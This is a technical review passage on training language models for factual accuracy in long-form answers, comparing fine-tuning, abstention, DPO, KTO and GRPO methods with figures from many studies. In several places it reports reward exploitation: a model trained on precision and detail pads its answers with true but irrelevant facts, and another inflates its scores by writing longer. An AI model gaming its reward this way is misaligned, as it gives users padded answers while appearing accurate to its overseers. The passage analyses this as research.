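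*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports larger gains from training on a model's own answers. The researchers trained three 7B chat models on biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions. They split each model's drafts into claims, removed the doubtful ones and merged the rest into new training examples. They tested two ways of finding doubtful claims. One compared claims with a reference document, and the other used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

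Fine-tuning on examples filtered with the probe gave the highest precision in all nine combinations of model and subject, ahead of the document filter by 0.1 to 7.9 points. For Mistral's biographies, precision was 29.6% before training, 54.9% after training on Wikipedia text, 69.5% with the document filter and 76.6% with the probe. But even removing claims at random raised it to 53.4%, so about half of the gain did not depend on which claims were removed. The average biography shrank from 63 claims to between 10 and 11. Much of that cut was deliberate, because the researchers kept the training examples equally short in every condition. The probe also tended to keep less specific claims, which are easier to get right but less informative.

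The filters in the last two rows of the table start from human answers. The low-confidence filter, which Wu and colleagues developed, removes claims that the model gives a low probability. It reduced unsupported claims in biographies by about a third, with almost no loss of supported ones. Becker and colleagues' own method, Recall Rewrite, is stricter. Another model writes five questions about each claim, and the base model answers each question twice. The claim stays if at least two questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce one that contradicts it.

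Recall Rewrite reduced unsupported claims in biographies from about 9,000 to 2,000, but it also halved the supported ones. Most of the Recall Rewrite model's refusals were about people the standard model wrote falsehoods about, but others were plainly unhelpful. On an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

### Teaching a model to express doubt

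Developers can change the answers to unknown examples to "I don't know" instead of deleting the examples. When Gekhman and colleagues did this, accuracy at the best stopping point rose from 43.0% to 61.8% on the questions the model chose to answer, but it answered only 58.7% of all questions. Out of every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22, and right answers fell from 43 to about 36.

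Long answers usually mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't, so refusing to answer would also withhold the known ones. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) split a model's answers into claims and rewrote some of the false ones as specific doubts, such as "I am not sure when she was born". After SFT on the rewritten answers, the average number of false claims per biography fell from 27.9 to 11.4 for Mistral 7B and from 20.4 to 11.5 for Llama 3 8B. Judging by the reported precision, correct claims also fell, from about 18 to 14 and from about 22 to 16. On LongFact, only about 44% of the doubts concerned specific facts that the model could not supply.

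Wu and colleagues tried to avoid losing detail by leaving the example answers intact and adding a list of uncertain claims at the end. The main answers were about as helpful and accurate as before, but the models' warnings separated false claims from true ones with a balanced accuracy of only 50% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Even with the best possible cut-off, the confidence measure behind the warnings would have reached only about 62%.

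The right balance between detail and caution depends on the use, so *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) trains models to answer only what they can get right, with a setting that lets developers choose how much completeness to give up for correctness.

### Supplying the facts in the prompt

If the prompt contains every fact the answer needs, training no longer rewards a model for stating things it does not know. He, Yen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write from a list of claims without adding any others (*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*). Some tasks required the model to use every claim on the list, and others let it select the relevant ones.

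In the SFT stage, the researchers extracted a list of claims from each existing example and kept only the examples whose answers closely matched their lists. The second stage used a version of DPO that adjusts for length. The researchers randomly deleted some claims from each list and had the SFT model write a new answer from the shorter list. Either answer can be the preferred one, depending on which list is in the prompt, because the original contains claims that the shorter list doesn't support. If a reference model assigned the new answer a much lower probability than the original as a response to the instruction, the researchers used the full list and preferred the original. Otherwise they used the shorter list and preferred the new answer.

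| Measure (%) | Before training | After SFT | After both stages | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 when all claims are required | 69.1 | 81.9 | 91.0 | 90.5 |
| Answers with exactly the required claims | 3.7 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 27.9 |
| Precision when the model selects claims | 73.6 | 87.6 | 93.3 | 90.2 |
| Answers with no added claims when it selects | 36.7 | 57.8 | 52.9 | 67.7 |

The F1 score here combines precision with the share of supplied claims that the answer includes, so it needs no arbitrary *K*. SFT accounted for more than half of the gain in F1 and about 70% of the gain in precision. The preference stage raised both further, but when the model could choose which claims to include, a slightly larger share of its answers added claims that weren't supplied. When the model had to include every supplied claim, 72% of its answers still added or omitted something after both stages.

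An answer that simply pasted the claims together would score perfectly on these measures, so He and colleagues also had a model grader rate how well the answers followed the instructions. Pasted lists averaged 2.01 out of 5, compared with 3.75 for the original model and 3.92 for the fully trained one. Training therefore did not teach the model merely to copy claims, though the rating does not measure organisation separately.

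The method makes an answer faithful to the list of claims the model is given, whether or not those claims are true. One task supplied false claims, such as that Oscar Wilde discovered quantum mechanics, and training raised the model's F1 on that task from 23.7% to 81.0%. Factual accuracy therefore depends on where the claims come from. When He and colleagues supplied claims from retrieved Wikipedia passages, the share of expected short answers that appeared in the model's long answers rose from 52.5% to 61.5%.

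### How much the examples matter

The quality of training examples affects a model's general ability as well as its accuracy. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on three public collections of examples, using the same settings each time. Its average score on 14 benchmarks rose from 41.7 to 47.7, 50.3 or 51.4, depending on the collection. They then used a model to grade the examples in the two best collections and combined the good ones. This mixture had 14% fewer examples than the smaller of the two collections, yet training on it matched or beat training on either one on key benchmarks. The benchmarks cover skills such as reasoning, mathematics and coding, not the accuracy of long answers.

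Becker and colleagues found that the number of training examples had little effect on the accuracy of long answers. They trained Qwen3-4B on Tülu 3, a collection of about 940,000 examples that Djuhera and colleagues also used, and measured a precision of 79.1% on WildHalu and 34.4% on biographies. Training on their own 3,468 unfiltered conversations gave 76.6% and 36.0%.

On a second model, OLMo 3 7B, they also compared improving the examples with adding more stages of training. Applying Recall Rewrite to the examples raised precision on WildHalu from 77.9% to 82.7%, while the developers' DPO and reinforcement learning stages raised it to 78.5%. On biographies, the extra stages helped more, raising precision from 30.7% to 51.8%, while Recall Rewrite raised it from 37.3% to 47.3%. The developers had used different data and were not training specifically for factual accuracy. Refusals also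 contributed to both gains on biographies, since the developers' final model declined 229 of the 500 and the Recall Rewrite model declined 120.

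## What does DPO change, and what does it cost?

DPO trains the model on a worse answer as well as a better one, so it can directly make false claims less likely instead of only making true ones more likely. The effect depends on how developers choose the better answer. If they choose it for general helpfulness, the model tends to write longer answers with more false claims. Choosing for factual accuracy usually makes false claims rarer, but the answers may also lose detail or become less well organised.

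### The loss, term by term

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed DPO as a shortcut. Developers had been training a separate reward model on people's preferences and then using reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the language model's answers. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss, which for each pair is

*L* = −log σ(*β*(*R*₊ − *R*₋))

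Here *R*₊ describes the better answer and *R*₋ the worse one. Each is a log-ratio:

*R* = log(*P*(answer | question) / *P*ref(answer | question))

*P* is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer, and *P*ref is the probability that the reference model, a frozen copy made before DPO, gives to the same answer. The log-ratio starts at 0 and becomes positive if the answer grows more likely. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. This value represents the probability that the better answer would win a comparison.

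*β* comes from the older procedure, which maximises an answer's reward minus *β* times a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The best model for that goal gives each answer a probability proportional to *P*ref × exp(reward/*β*). Solving for the reward gives *βR* plus a term that depends only on the question. That term is the same for both answers, so it cancels from the difference between their rewards. Developers therefore don't need to train a reward model.

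The table shows the loss for one pair with *β* = 0.1.

| Situation | *R*₊ | *R*₋ | *β*(*R*₊ − *R*₋) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Better answer more likely, worse answer less likely | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Both answers less likely | −5 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

In the second row, the better answer is about seven times as likely as before, and the worse one about a twentieth as likely. In the third row, both answers are less likely than before, the better one by a factor of about 150 and the worse one by a factor of about 22,000. The loss is the same in both rows because it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios.

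A smaller *β* lets the model drift further. For the loss to fall to 0.1, the gap must reach about 22.5 when *β* is 0.1, but only 4.5 when *β* is 0.5. Training also gives less weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly. The weight is proportional to σ(*β*(*R*₋ − *R*₊)), which is 0.50 before training and 0.38 in the two later rows. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's text could degenerate.

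The formula also shows how a pair can isolate an error. If two answers about bread are identical until one has "carbon dioxide" where the other has "oxygen", the words before that point have the same probability in both, so those probabilities cancel out of the gap. Training then makes "carbon" more likely relative to "oxygen".

### Why both answers can become less likely

If both answers lose probability, other answers must gain it. This does no harm if the model switches to "CO₂", but the loss doesn't stop it from switching to another wrong gas. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the better answer's probability "likelihood displacement". In *Unintentional Unalignment*, they show that it can happen even with one question and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on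 average, and much of it went to "Yes".

The effect also appeared with full-length answers. When the researchers used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that likelihoods fall on test data as well as on the training pairs.

Razin and colleagues trace the problem to pairs whose two answers have similar representations inside the model. Removing those pairs kept the model from losing its refusals, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. Overlap in wording predicted poorly which pairs were harmful, so developers cannot find them just by reading. Factuality pairs could cause the same problem, since they usually consist of two answers from the same model to the same question, but these experiments did not measure the accuracy of long answers.

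### Making pairs from fact checks

Developers can make factuality pairs without human labels:

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. A fact-checking program measures the factual precision of each answer.
3. The answer with the higher score becomes the better one in a pair, and ties are dropped.
4. DPO trains the model on the pairs.

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used every possible pair of answers, so ten biographies of one person gave up to 45 pairs. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) instead generated four answers per question and paired only the best with the worst. It also tried using all sufficiently different pairs, which increased the number of pairs from 3,315 to 5,126 but left the model's accuracy on biographies almost the same.

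FactTune, a method from Tian and colleagues, has two versions. One scores claims using FActScore, with Wikipedia as the reference text. The other needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, and Llama-1 7B answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of those answers that agree with the most common one. The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer for Llama-2 7B.

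| Training | Biographies: correct | Incorrect | Precision (%) | Medical answers: correct | Incorrect | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1 | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5 |
| DPO, Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3 |
| DPO, confidence scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6 | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4 |

DPO with Wikipedia-based scores cut errors by more than half in biographies and by about half in medical answers, and the number of correct claims also rose. FActScore was used both to choose the training pairs and to measure the results, so people also checked answers from Llama-1. By their count, precision rose from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical questions, so most of the gain was real. But the test covered only 59 well-known people and 50 common medical conditions.

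The comparison between SFT and DPO also favoured DPO. The SFT model learned from all the sampled answers, including the inaccurate ones, while DPO used the fact checks. A fairer comparison would also train a model by SFT on only the most accurate answers.

The prose changed too. Sentences became simpler and more direct, and GPT-4 judged the DPO model's answers less conversational than the SFT model's for 77.5% of Llama-1 questions and 65.6% of Llama-2 ones. The researchers also give an example of biographies whose facts were accurate but no longer in a natural chronological order. A score based on the share of true claims does nothing to prevent this. (A later section covers LongDPO, which uses preference pairs to improve long-form writing more broadly.)

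### When ordinary preferences add errors

Lin and colleagues studied training in which factual accuracy is only one of several aims. In their pilot on biographies, Llama-2 7B scored 39.1% on FActScore before any further training, and 55.4% when given retrieved documents. Training the model with DPO to prefer the answers written with retrieval over its unaided answers lowered the score from 39.1% to 23.5%. Training it to prefer its own more accurate answers over its less accurate ones raised the score from 39.1% to 41.6%.

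The researchers attribute this to facts in the retrieved text that the model did not know, which is the problem described in the section on SFT. The pairs may also have taught the model to imitate the detail of a researched answer when it had no retrieved text to draw on, because every better answer came from retrieval and every worse one from memory.

FLAME therefore separates instructions that call for facts from those that do not. In its SFT stage, the model learns from its own answers to the first kind and from human answers to the second. The DPO stage combines two kinds of pairs. For helpfulness pairs, the SFT model judges which answer follows the instruction better. For factuality pairs, which cover only the instructions that call for facts, a retrieval-based checker chooses the answer with the higher share of correct claims. FLAME discards a factuality pair if the two answers differ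 too much in helpfulness.

The table shows the published results for Llama-2 70B. The last column is the win rate on AlpacaEval's general instructions against the model trained with ordinary SFT and helpfulness pairs.

| Training | Biographies: FActScore (%) | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1 |
| Ordinary SFT, then helpfulness pairs | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0 |
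| Ordinary SFT, then factuality pairs | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8 |
| Ordinary SFT, then both | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 | 51.7 |
| Factuality-aware SFT | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 29.1 |
| Factuality-aware SFT, then helpfulness pairs | 46.3 | 24.0 | 28.7 | 50.4 |
| Factuality-aware SFT, then both (full FLAME) | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2 |

Ordinary preference training raised the answers' win rate with the grader but made them less accurate. After ordinary SFT, training on the helpfulness pairs added 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 incorrect ones to the average biography, so about 30% of the extra claims were correct. Biographies became 22% longer and AlpacaEval answers 64% longer, so some of the higher win rate may reflect a grader bias toward longer answers. On AlpacaFact, however, the same training raised precision from 38.6% to 41.6%.

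The full method scored 5.6 points higher than ordinary SFT and DPO on biographies. About 4.0 of those points came from changing the SFT examples and 1.6 from adding factuality pairs. It still scored lower than factuality-aware SFT alone, though its biographies contained six more correct claims. None of the trained models matched the original Llama-2 70B, which scored 53.1% when its prompt included five example biographies. A later section covers the results of Amatya and colleagues' attempt to reproduce FLAME.

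### Choosing pairs for fluency or correctness

Training on helpfulness pairs can lower accuracy if the grader that chooses them favours fluent, detailed prose. *RLearner-LLM* (Bao, Denny and colleagues, 2026) studied this with explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions in biology, medicine and law. It measured correctness with an entailment model, a small classifier that estimates whether one text implies another. An explanation scores well if it implies the correct option.

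In 69 of 100 comparisons, GPT-4o-mini preferred wordy explanations from an SFT version of Llama-2 13B to shorter ones from a DPO version, although the DPO version had far higher entailment scores. If a developer used GPT-4o-mini to label those pairs, DPO would train a model to favour the wordier text.

To address this, the researchers choose pairs by combining the entailment score with a second model's rating of the explanation's quality. They argue that entailment alone rewards explanations that merely repeat the answer, while quality ratings alone favour wordiness. Training on pairs chosen this way raised entailment in 11 of 15 combinations of model and subject.

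The evidence for the combination is weaker than that total suggests. On one biology course, Llama-2's entailment score rose from 0.06 after SFT to between 0.29 and 0.30 with pairs chosen by quality ratings alone, and to 0.32 with the combined score. Quality ratings alone therefore produced most of the improvement. The study also used the same entailment model to choose the training pairs and to measure the results. The entailment score measures whether an explanation leads to the right option, not whether each statement in it is true.

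In another test, GPT-4o-mini chose its own explanations over the trained Qwen3 model's in 95 of 100 comparisons. Bao and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards longer explanations, but GPT-4o-mini may also be biased towards its own text, or its explanations may have been better.

### Labelling sentences instead of pairs

The better answer in a pair may contain several false sentences, and DPO makes them more likely, along with the true ones. Labelling each sentence would be more precise, but DPO needs pairs, and a sentence about someone's birthplace in one answer may have no counterpart in the other.

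Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO) avoids the need for pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each training answer needs only a label of good or bad. With the standard equal weights, the losses are

good answer: *L* = 1 − σ(*β*(*R* − *z*))

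bad answer: *L* = 1 − σ(*β*(*z* − *R*))

*R* is the same log-ratio as in DPO. The reference point *z* measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model overall. If the model raises the probability of a good answer only by drifting overall, *z* rises too, so the model gains little.

With *β* = 0.1 and *z* = 0, the loss on a good answer is 0.50 before training, 0.45 if its log-ratio rises to +2 and 0.62 if it falls to −5. KTO therefore penalises a fall in the good answer's probability, however far the bad answer's probability falls. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn, however, that both kinds of answer can still lose probability if the training steps are too large.

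In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed DPO. On Llama-7B, it still beat DPO after the researchers removed 90% of the good examples. These tests covered general helpfulness and skills such as mathematics, not the accuracy of long answers.

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) extends KTO to single sentences. It labels a sentence as good only if Wikipedia supports every claim in it. It applies the KTO loss to each sentence separately, with the question and all earlier sentences as the prompt. A second KTO loss covers the whole answer, which counts as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75. The total loss is the whole-answer loss plus twice the sentence loss. Training runs for three rounds, each with new answers from the latest model, and includes general preference data.

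| Model | F1@100 before → after | Precision (%) | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 61.7 → 86.5 | 77.4 → 79.6 | 67 → 135 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 66.9 → 82.3 | 74.4 → 78.3 | 82 → 107 |
| Llama-3 8B | 80.0 → 87.3 | 71.9 → 78.5 | 122 → 133 |

For Gemma on these LongFact questions, nearly all the gain in F1@100 came from writing more. Its answers doubled in length, and unsupported claims rose from about 15 to 28 per answer. The threshold for a good answer helps explain this. An answer with 60 claims, all supported, has an F1@100 of exactly 0.75 and counts as bad, while one with 100 claims, 24 of them unsupported, scores 0.76 and counts as good. Llama-3, which already wrote long answers, gained more in precision.

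The researchers also trained Gemma for a single round with parts of the method removed. With nothing removed, F1@100 was 77.1 and precision was 78.4%. Without the sentence labels, they fell to 73.1 and 73.3%. Without the general preference data, the model often repeated itself, and precision fell to 65.7%.

One of these tests comes close to the fair comparison that FactTune lacked. SFT on selected good answers gave a precision of 77.9%, almost as high as the full method's, but an F1@100 of only 68.3. This suggests that the preference-style loss mainly increased the number of correct claims. The same kind of checker labelled the training answers and scored the final ones, so some of the gain may be specific to that checker. A later section describes how Amatya and colleagues also tested FactAlign.

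*Mask-DPO* (2025) adds sentence-level correctness labels to DPO. It still trains on pairs of answers, but uses only the correct sentences in the better answer and the incorrect ones in the worse answer. This avoids rewarding false sentences in the better answer.

### Pairs without an outside fact-checker

Checking every claim is expensive. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* that FactTune would need two million calls to GPT-3.5 for the training questions in LongFact. Their method, ACPO, relies instead on agreement among the model's answers. It assumes that correct claims tend to recur across those answers, while invented ones vary.

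The model answers each question 30 times. A program splits the answers into sentences, and a small language model groups sentences with similar meanings. An answer gains one point for each sentence whose group has at least two members and loses one point for each other sentence. DPO then trains on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Once the answers exist, scoring takes 3.3 seconds per question, compared with 1,376 seconds when GPT-4 extracts and checks the claims.

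The table compares ACPO with FactAlign. The figures are precision on FActScore and, in brackets, the average number of claims per answer.

| Model and questions | Before training | FactAlign | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, LongFact | 79.8% (121) | 83.3% (120) | 82.1% (144) |
| Llama-3 8B, biographies | 55.9% (61) | 57.1% (57) | 58.0% (68) |
| Phi-3 Mini, LongFact | 78.0% (90) | 81.2% (114) | 84.6% (71) |
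| Phi-3 Mini, biographies | 41.7% (88) | 47.1% (101) | 51.8% (67) |

ACPO's precision was higher than FactAlign's in three of the four tests and averaged 1.95 points higher across all four. On Phi-3, however, ACPO's answers lost a lot of detail. Multiplying precision by the number of claims gives about 60 supported claims per LongFact answer for ACPO and 92 for FactAlign. On Llama-3, ACPO had more supported claims on both question sets.

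ACPO rewards agreement among a model's answers, so it also rewards a mistake that appears in most of them, such as the claim that yeast gives off oxygen. After a second round of training, Phi-3's consistency score on biographies rose, but its precision fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting.

### How length gets into the pairs

A small preference for longer answers in the training pairs can make the trained model's answers much longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied two collections of human preferences in which the preferred answers were 5% and 8% longer on average. After DPO, the models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the collections, and a smaller *β* made them longer still. This is often called length exploitation. DPO is sensitive to length partly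 because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer has more terms that can widen the gap between the two answers' log-ratios.

Park and colleagues corrected for this inside the loss:

*L* = −log σ(*β*(*R*₊ − *R*₋) + *α*(*n*₊ − *n*₋))

Here *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the lengths of the two answers in tokens, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. When the better answer is longer, the new term already makes the loss smaller, so the model learns less from that pair. It learns more from pairs in which the better answer is shorter. The corrected models had win rates up to about 20% higher than standard DPO models that wrote answers of the same average length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a different correction and reports better results with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

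Factuality pairs often have the opposite bias, towards short answers. Chance has a large effect on precision when an answer makes only a few claims, so short answers often get both the highest and the lowest scores. This alone need not make the preferred answers shorter on average, but longer answers also go into finer detail, and the resulting errors lower their precision.

Developers can limit this by pairing answers of similar length, so that length no longer predicts which one is better. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues tested a form of this with ACPO. Phi-3's better answers were on average 6% shorter than its worse ones, because its sentences lost points more often than they earned them, while Llama-3's better answers were 5% longer. In a version of ACPO that used the five best and five worst answers to each question, they replaced one of the worse answers with another chosen for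 its length, which brought the average lengths to within about 1% of each other.

Phi-3 then made slightly more claims per answer (76 instead of 73 on LongFact) and Llama-3 made fewer (140 instead of 151). Precision rose by 0.3 to 1.1 points for both models on both sets of questions. But matching lengths restored only some of Phi-3's lost detail, since it had made 90 claims per answer before training. A model can avoid doubtful claims by being vaguer as well as by writing shorter answers.

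Brevity alone did not make Phi-3 more accurate, either. When the researchers trained it to always prefer the shortest answer, its biographies shrank to about 11 claims each, but precision was 42.8%, roughly the same as before training. Precision and length also do not measure whether people would prefer the new answers overall. In an experiment described in the next section, DPO for factual accuracy lowered the model's win rate.

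## Does training against a live fact-checker beat SFT and DPO?

In the fullest comparison so far, online reinforcement learning with a live fact-checker made answers about as accurate as DPO did, without lowering their overall quality as DPO did. But most of the advantage in quality came from a reward that also measured relevance. When the reward measured only accuracy, online training sometimes lowered quality more than DPO did.

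### How GRPO works

The main experiments here use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often four or eight.
2. A scorer gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. The result is the answer's advantage.
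4. The program adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The updated model answers the next question, and the cycle repeats.

If four answers earn rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the mean is 0.65 and the advantages are −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15. Comparing answers to the same question accounts for its difficulty, since a precision of 0.5 may be good for a biography of an obscure painter but poor for one of Napoleon. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

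The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rewards of 0.64, 0.65, 0.66 and 0.67 then give the same advantages as the rewards above, so tiny differences, which may be scoring errors, count as much as large ones. Some later versions skip this step. Most versions also limit how much one update can change the model, and they penalise drift from a frozen reference model, much as *β* does in DPO.

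Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training makes a false sentence in an above-average answer more likely along with the true ones, as DPO also does.

### SFT, DPO and GRPO from the same model

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in all three ways. They had another model write about 7,000 factual questions, and used 3,000 for SFT and 4,000 for DPO or GRPO. For SFT, the model wrote ten answers to each question, with its reasoning before each answer, and the researchers kept the answer with the highest precision on VeriScore. DPO started from the SFT model and used the two answers with the largest gap in precision, provided their lengths were within about 10% of each other. GRPO also started from the SFT model, which wrote four new answers to each question, and a live version of VeriScore searched the web to check them. The model itself had no web access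 in training or testing.

The table shows averages over six question sets. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's.

| Training | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

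SFT raised precision but reduced the number of supported claims by a quarter. DPO and GRPO were almost equal on precision, and each led on three of the six question sets. GRPO had more supported claims and a higher win rate than DPO on all six. Its win rate against the base model was 65.2% on LongFact and 59.8% on biographies, but between 47% and 53% on the other four sets. On most question sets, GRPO's answers were about as good overall as the base model's and much more accurate.

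When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, for example, the GRPO model gave a more accurate answer than the base model, but hardly a better written one. The base model gave a precise founding date, a founder and the number of emergency visits per year, and listed the philosopher W. V. Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. The GRPO model left out the founder, the visit numbers and Quine, but it repeated the founding year and the address, and added filler such as a remark that the hospital's history reflects "the evolution of psychiatric care".

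The researchers tested the models with the original VeriScore, whose claim extractor and verifier differ from the ones used in training. The test still follows the same procedure as the training reward, and no people checked the answers. (A later section covers an independent rerun with a smaller budget.)

Live checking was practical because the researchers ran VeriScore's steps in parallel, which cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. The checker alone used 32 high-end graphics processors. However, GRPO needed only 16,000 checks (four answers to each of 4,000 questions), whereas choosing the DPO pairs took about 40,000.

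Reinforcement learning doesn't improve accuracy if the reward measures something else. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, with similar models that lack this training. QwQ-32B had a precision of 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B, and DeepSeek-R1 had 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers suggest that the reasoning models' training focused on mathematics and coding and neglected factual accuracy. GPT-4o still preferred QwQ's answers to Qwen 2.5's in 68% of comparisons. All four models are old, and GPT-5.2's results on HALLUHARD's legal questions show that extended reasoning does not always reduce accuracy.

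### What the reward pays for

The reward for an answer with *S* supported claims out of *T* is

*R* = *S* / (*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *S*) + *μW*

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second term rewards detail. In the third term, *W* is 1 if a model grader prefers the answer to the base model's and 0 otherwise. The constants *λ* and *μ* are weights. An answer that does not follow the required format gets −1 instead.

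The added 1 also penalises very short answers. One true claim out of one scores 1/2 = 0.50 on the first term, while 20 out of 25 scores 20/26 = 0.77. But the penalty shrinks quickly as the number of claims grows, and four out of four scores 4/5 = 0.80. The table shows how the detail term changes these scores.

| Answer | First term only | With detail, *λ* = 0.01 | With detail, *λ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
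| 1 of 1 claims supported | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 20 of 25 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 1.07 |

The longer answer scores higher than the four-claim answer only with the larger weight. With *μ* = 0.1, the relevance term can also put the longer answer ahead, because an answer gains 0.1 if the grader prefers it to the base model's.

To find out what each term does, the researchers trained separate models with some of the terms removed.

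| Terms in the reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (*λ* = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision and detail without relevance gave the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims, but the lowest win rate, 36.9%. The model had learned to add true general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about him, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore counts these claims as supported, so a developer who relied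 on it alone would have chosen the model with the lowest win rate.

The model in the main comparison was trained on precision and relevance, with the weight on detail set to zero. It still made more supported claims than the base model or the SFT model. Rewarding precision alone also did not shorten answers here, although the researchers warn that it can.

### Offline training or the choice of pairs?

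DPO's win rate in this comparison may have been low because it trained on answers written in advance, because its pairs ignored relevance, or both. The precision-only GRPO model helps to separate these causes, since its reward also ignored relevance. Its win rate was 43.5%, 5.7 points above DPO's, and adding the relevance term raised it by another 10.9 points. This suggests that about a third of the gap between DPO and GRPO with the relevance term came from the training method and two-thirds from the relevance term. But each figure appears to come from a single training run, and nobody trained a DPO model on pairs that had passed a relevance check.

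*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) also found that offline training hurts performance. On tasks with and without checkable answers, DPO with freshly written answers performed about as well as GRPO, and both did much better than DPO with answers prepared beforehand. Even occasional updates to the answers recovered most of the difference. This suggests that stale data is more of a problem for DPO than its loss function, though the experiments did not focus on the accuracy of long answers.

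The best evidence on the choice of training signal comes from *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced KLCF. This method rewards a model for stating facts that its base version can already produce. Before training, the base model answers each question eight times, and a verifier checks the claims against Wikipedia. Removing duplicates and minor points from the supported claims leaves a checklist of about 11 facts per question. A small truthfulness model, trained on the supported and refuted claims, estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

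During training, each answer earns credit for three things:

- **Recall**, the share of the checklist that it states correctly.
- **Precision on the checklist**, which is the number of items it states correctly divided by the number it states correctly or contradicts.
- **Truthfulness**, the average score that the truthfulness model gives to all its claims.

Smaller terms cover general quality, length and format. If the base model wrote in one of its eight answers that yeast gives off carbon dioxide, that fact could go on the checklist, and an answer naming oxygen would lose credit. If the model named oxygen in all eight, the correct fact would never reach the checklist. The method therefore helps a model express what it already knows but does not teach it new facts.

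The researchers tested each combination of two signals and two training methods, starting from the same 14-billion-parameter SFT model. The table shows LongFact results, with recall at *K* = 64 and the win rate against the SFT model.

| Training | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 76.0 | 40.3 | – |
| DPO, pairs chosen by FActScore | 76.5 | 40.7 | 47.2 |
| GRPO, FActScore as the reward | 78.0 | 40.6 | 29.6 |
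| DPO, pairs chosen by KLCF's signals | 77.9 | 43.2 | 56.9 |
| GRPO, full KLCF reward | 78.3 | 66.8 | 79.3 |

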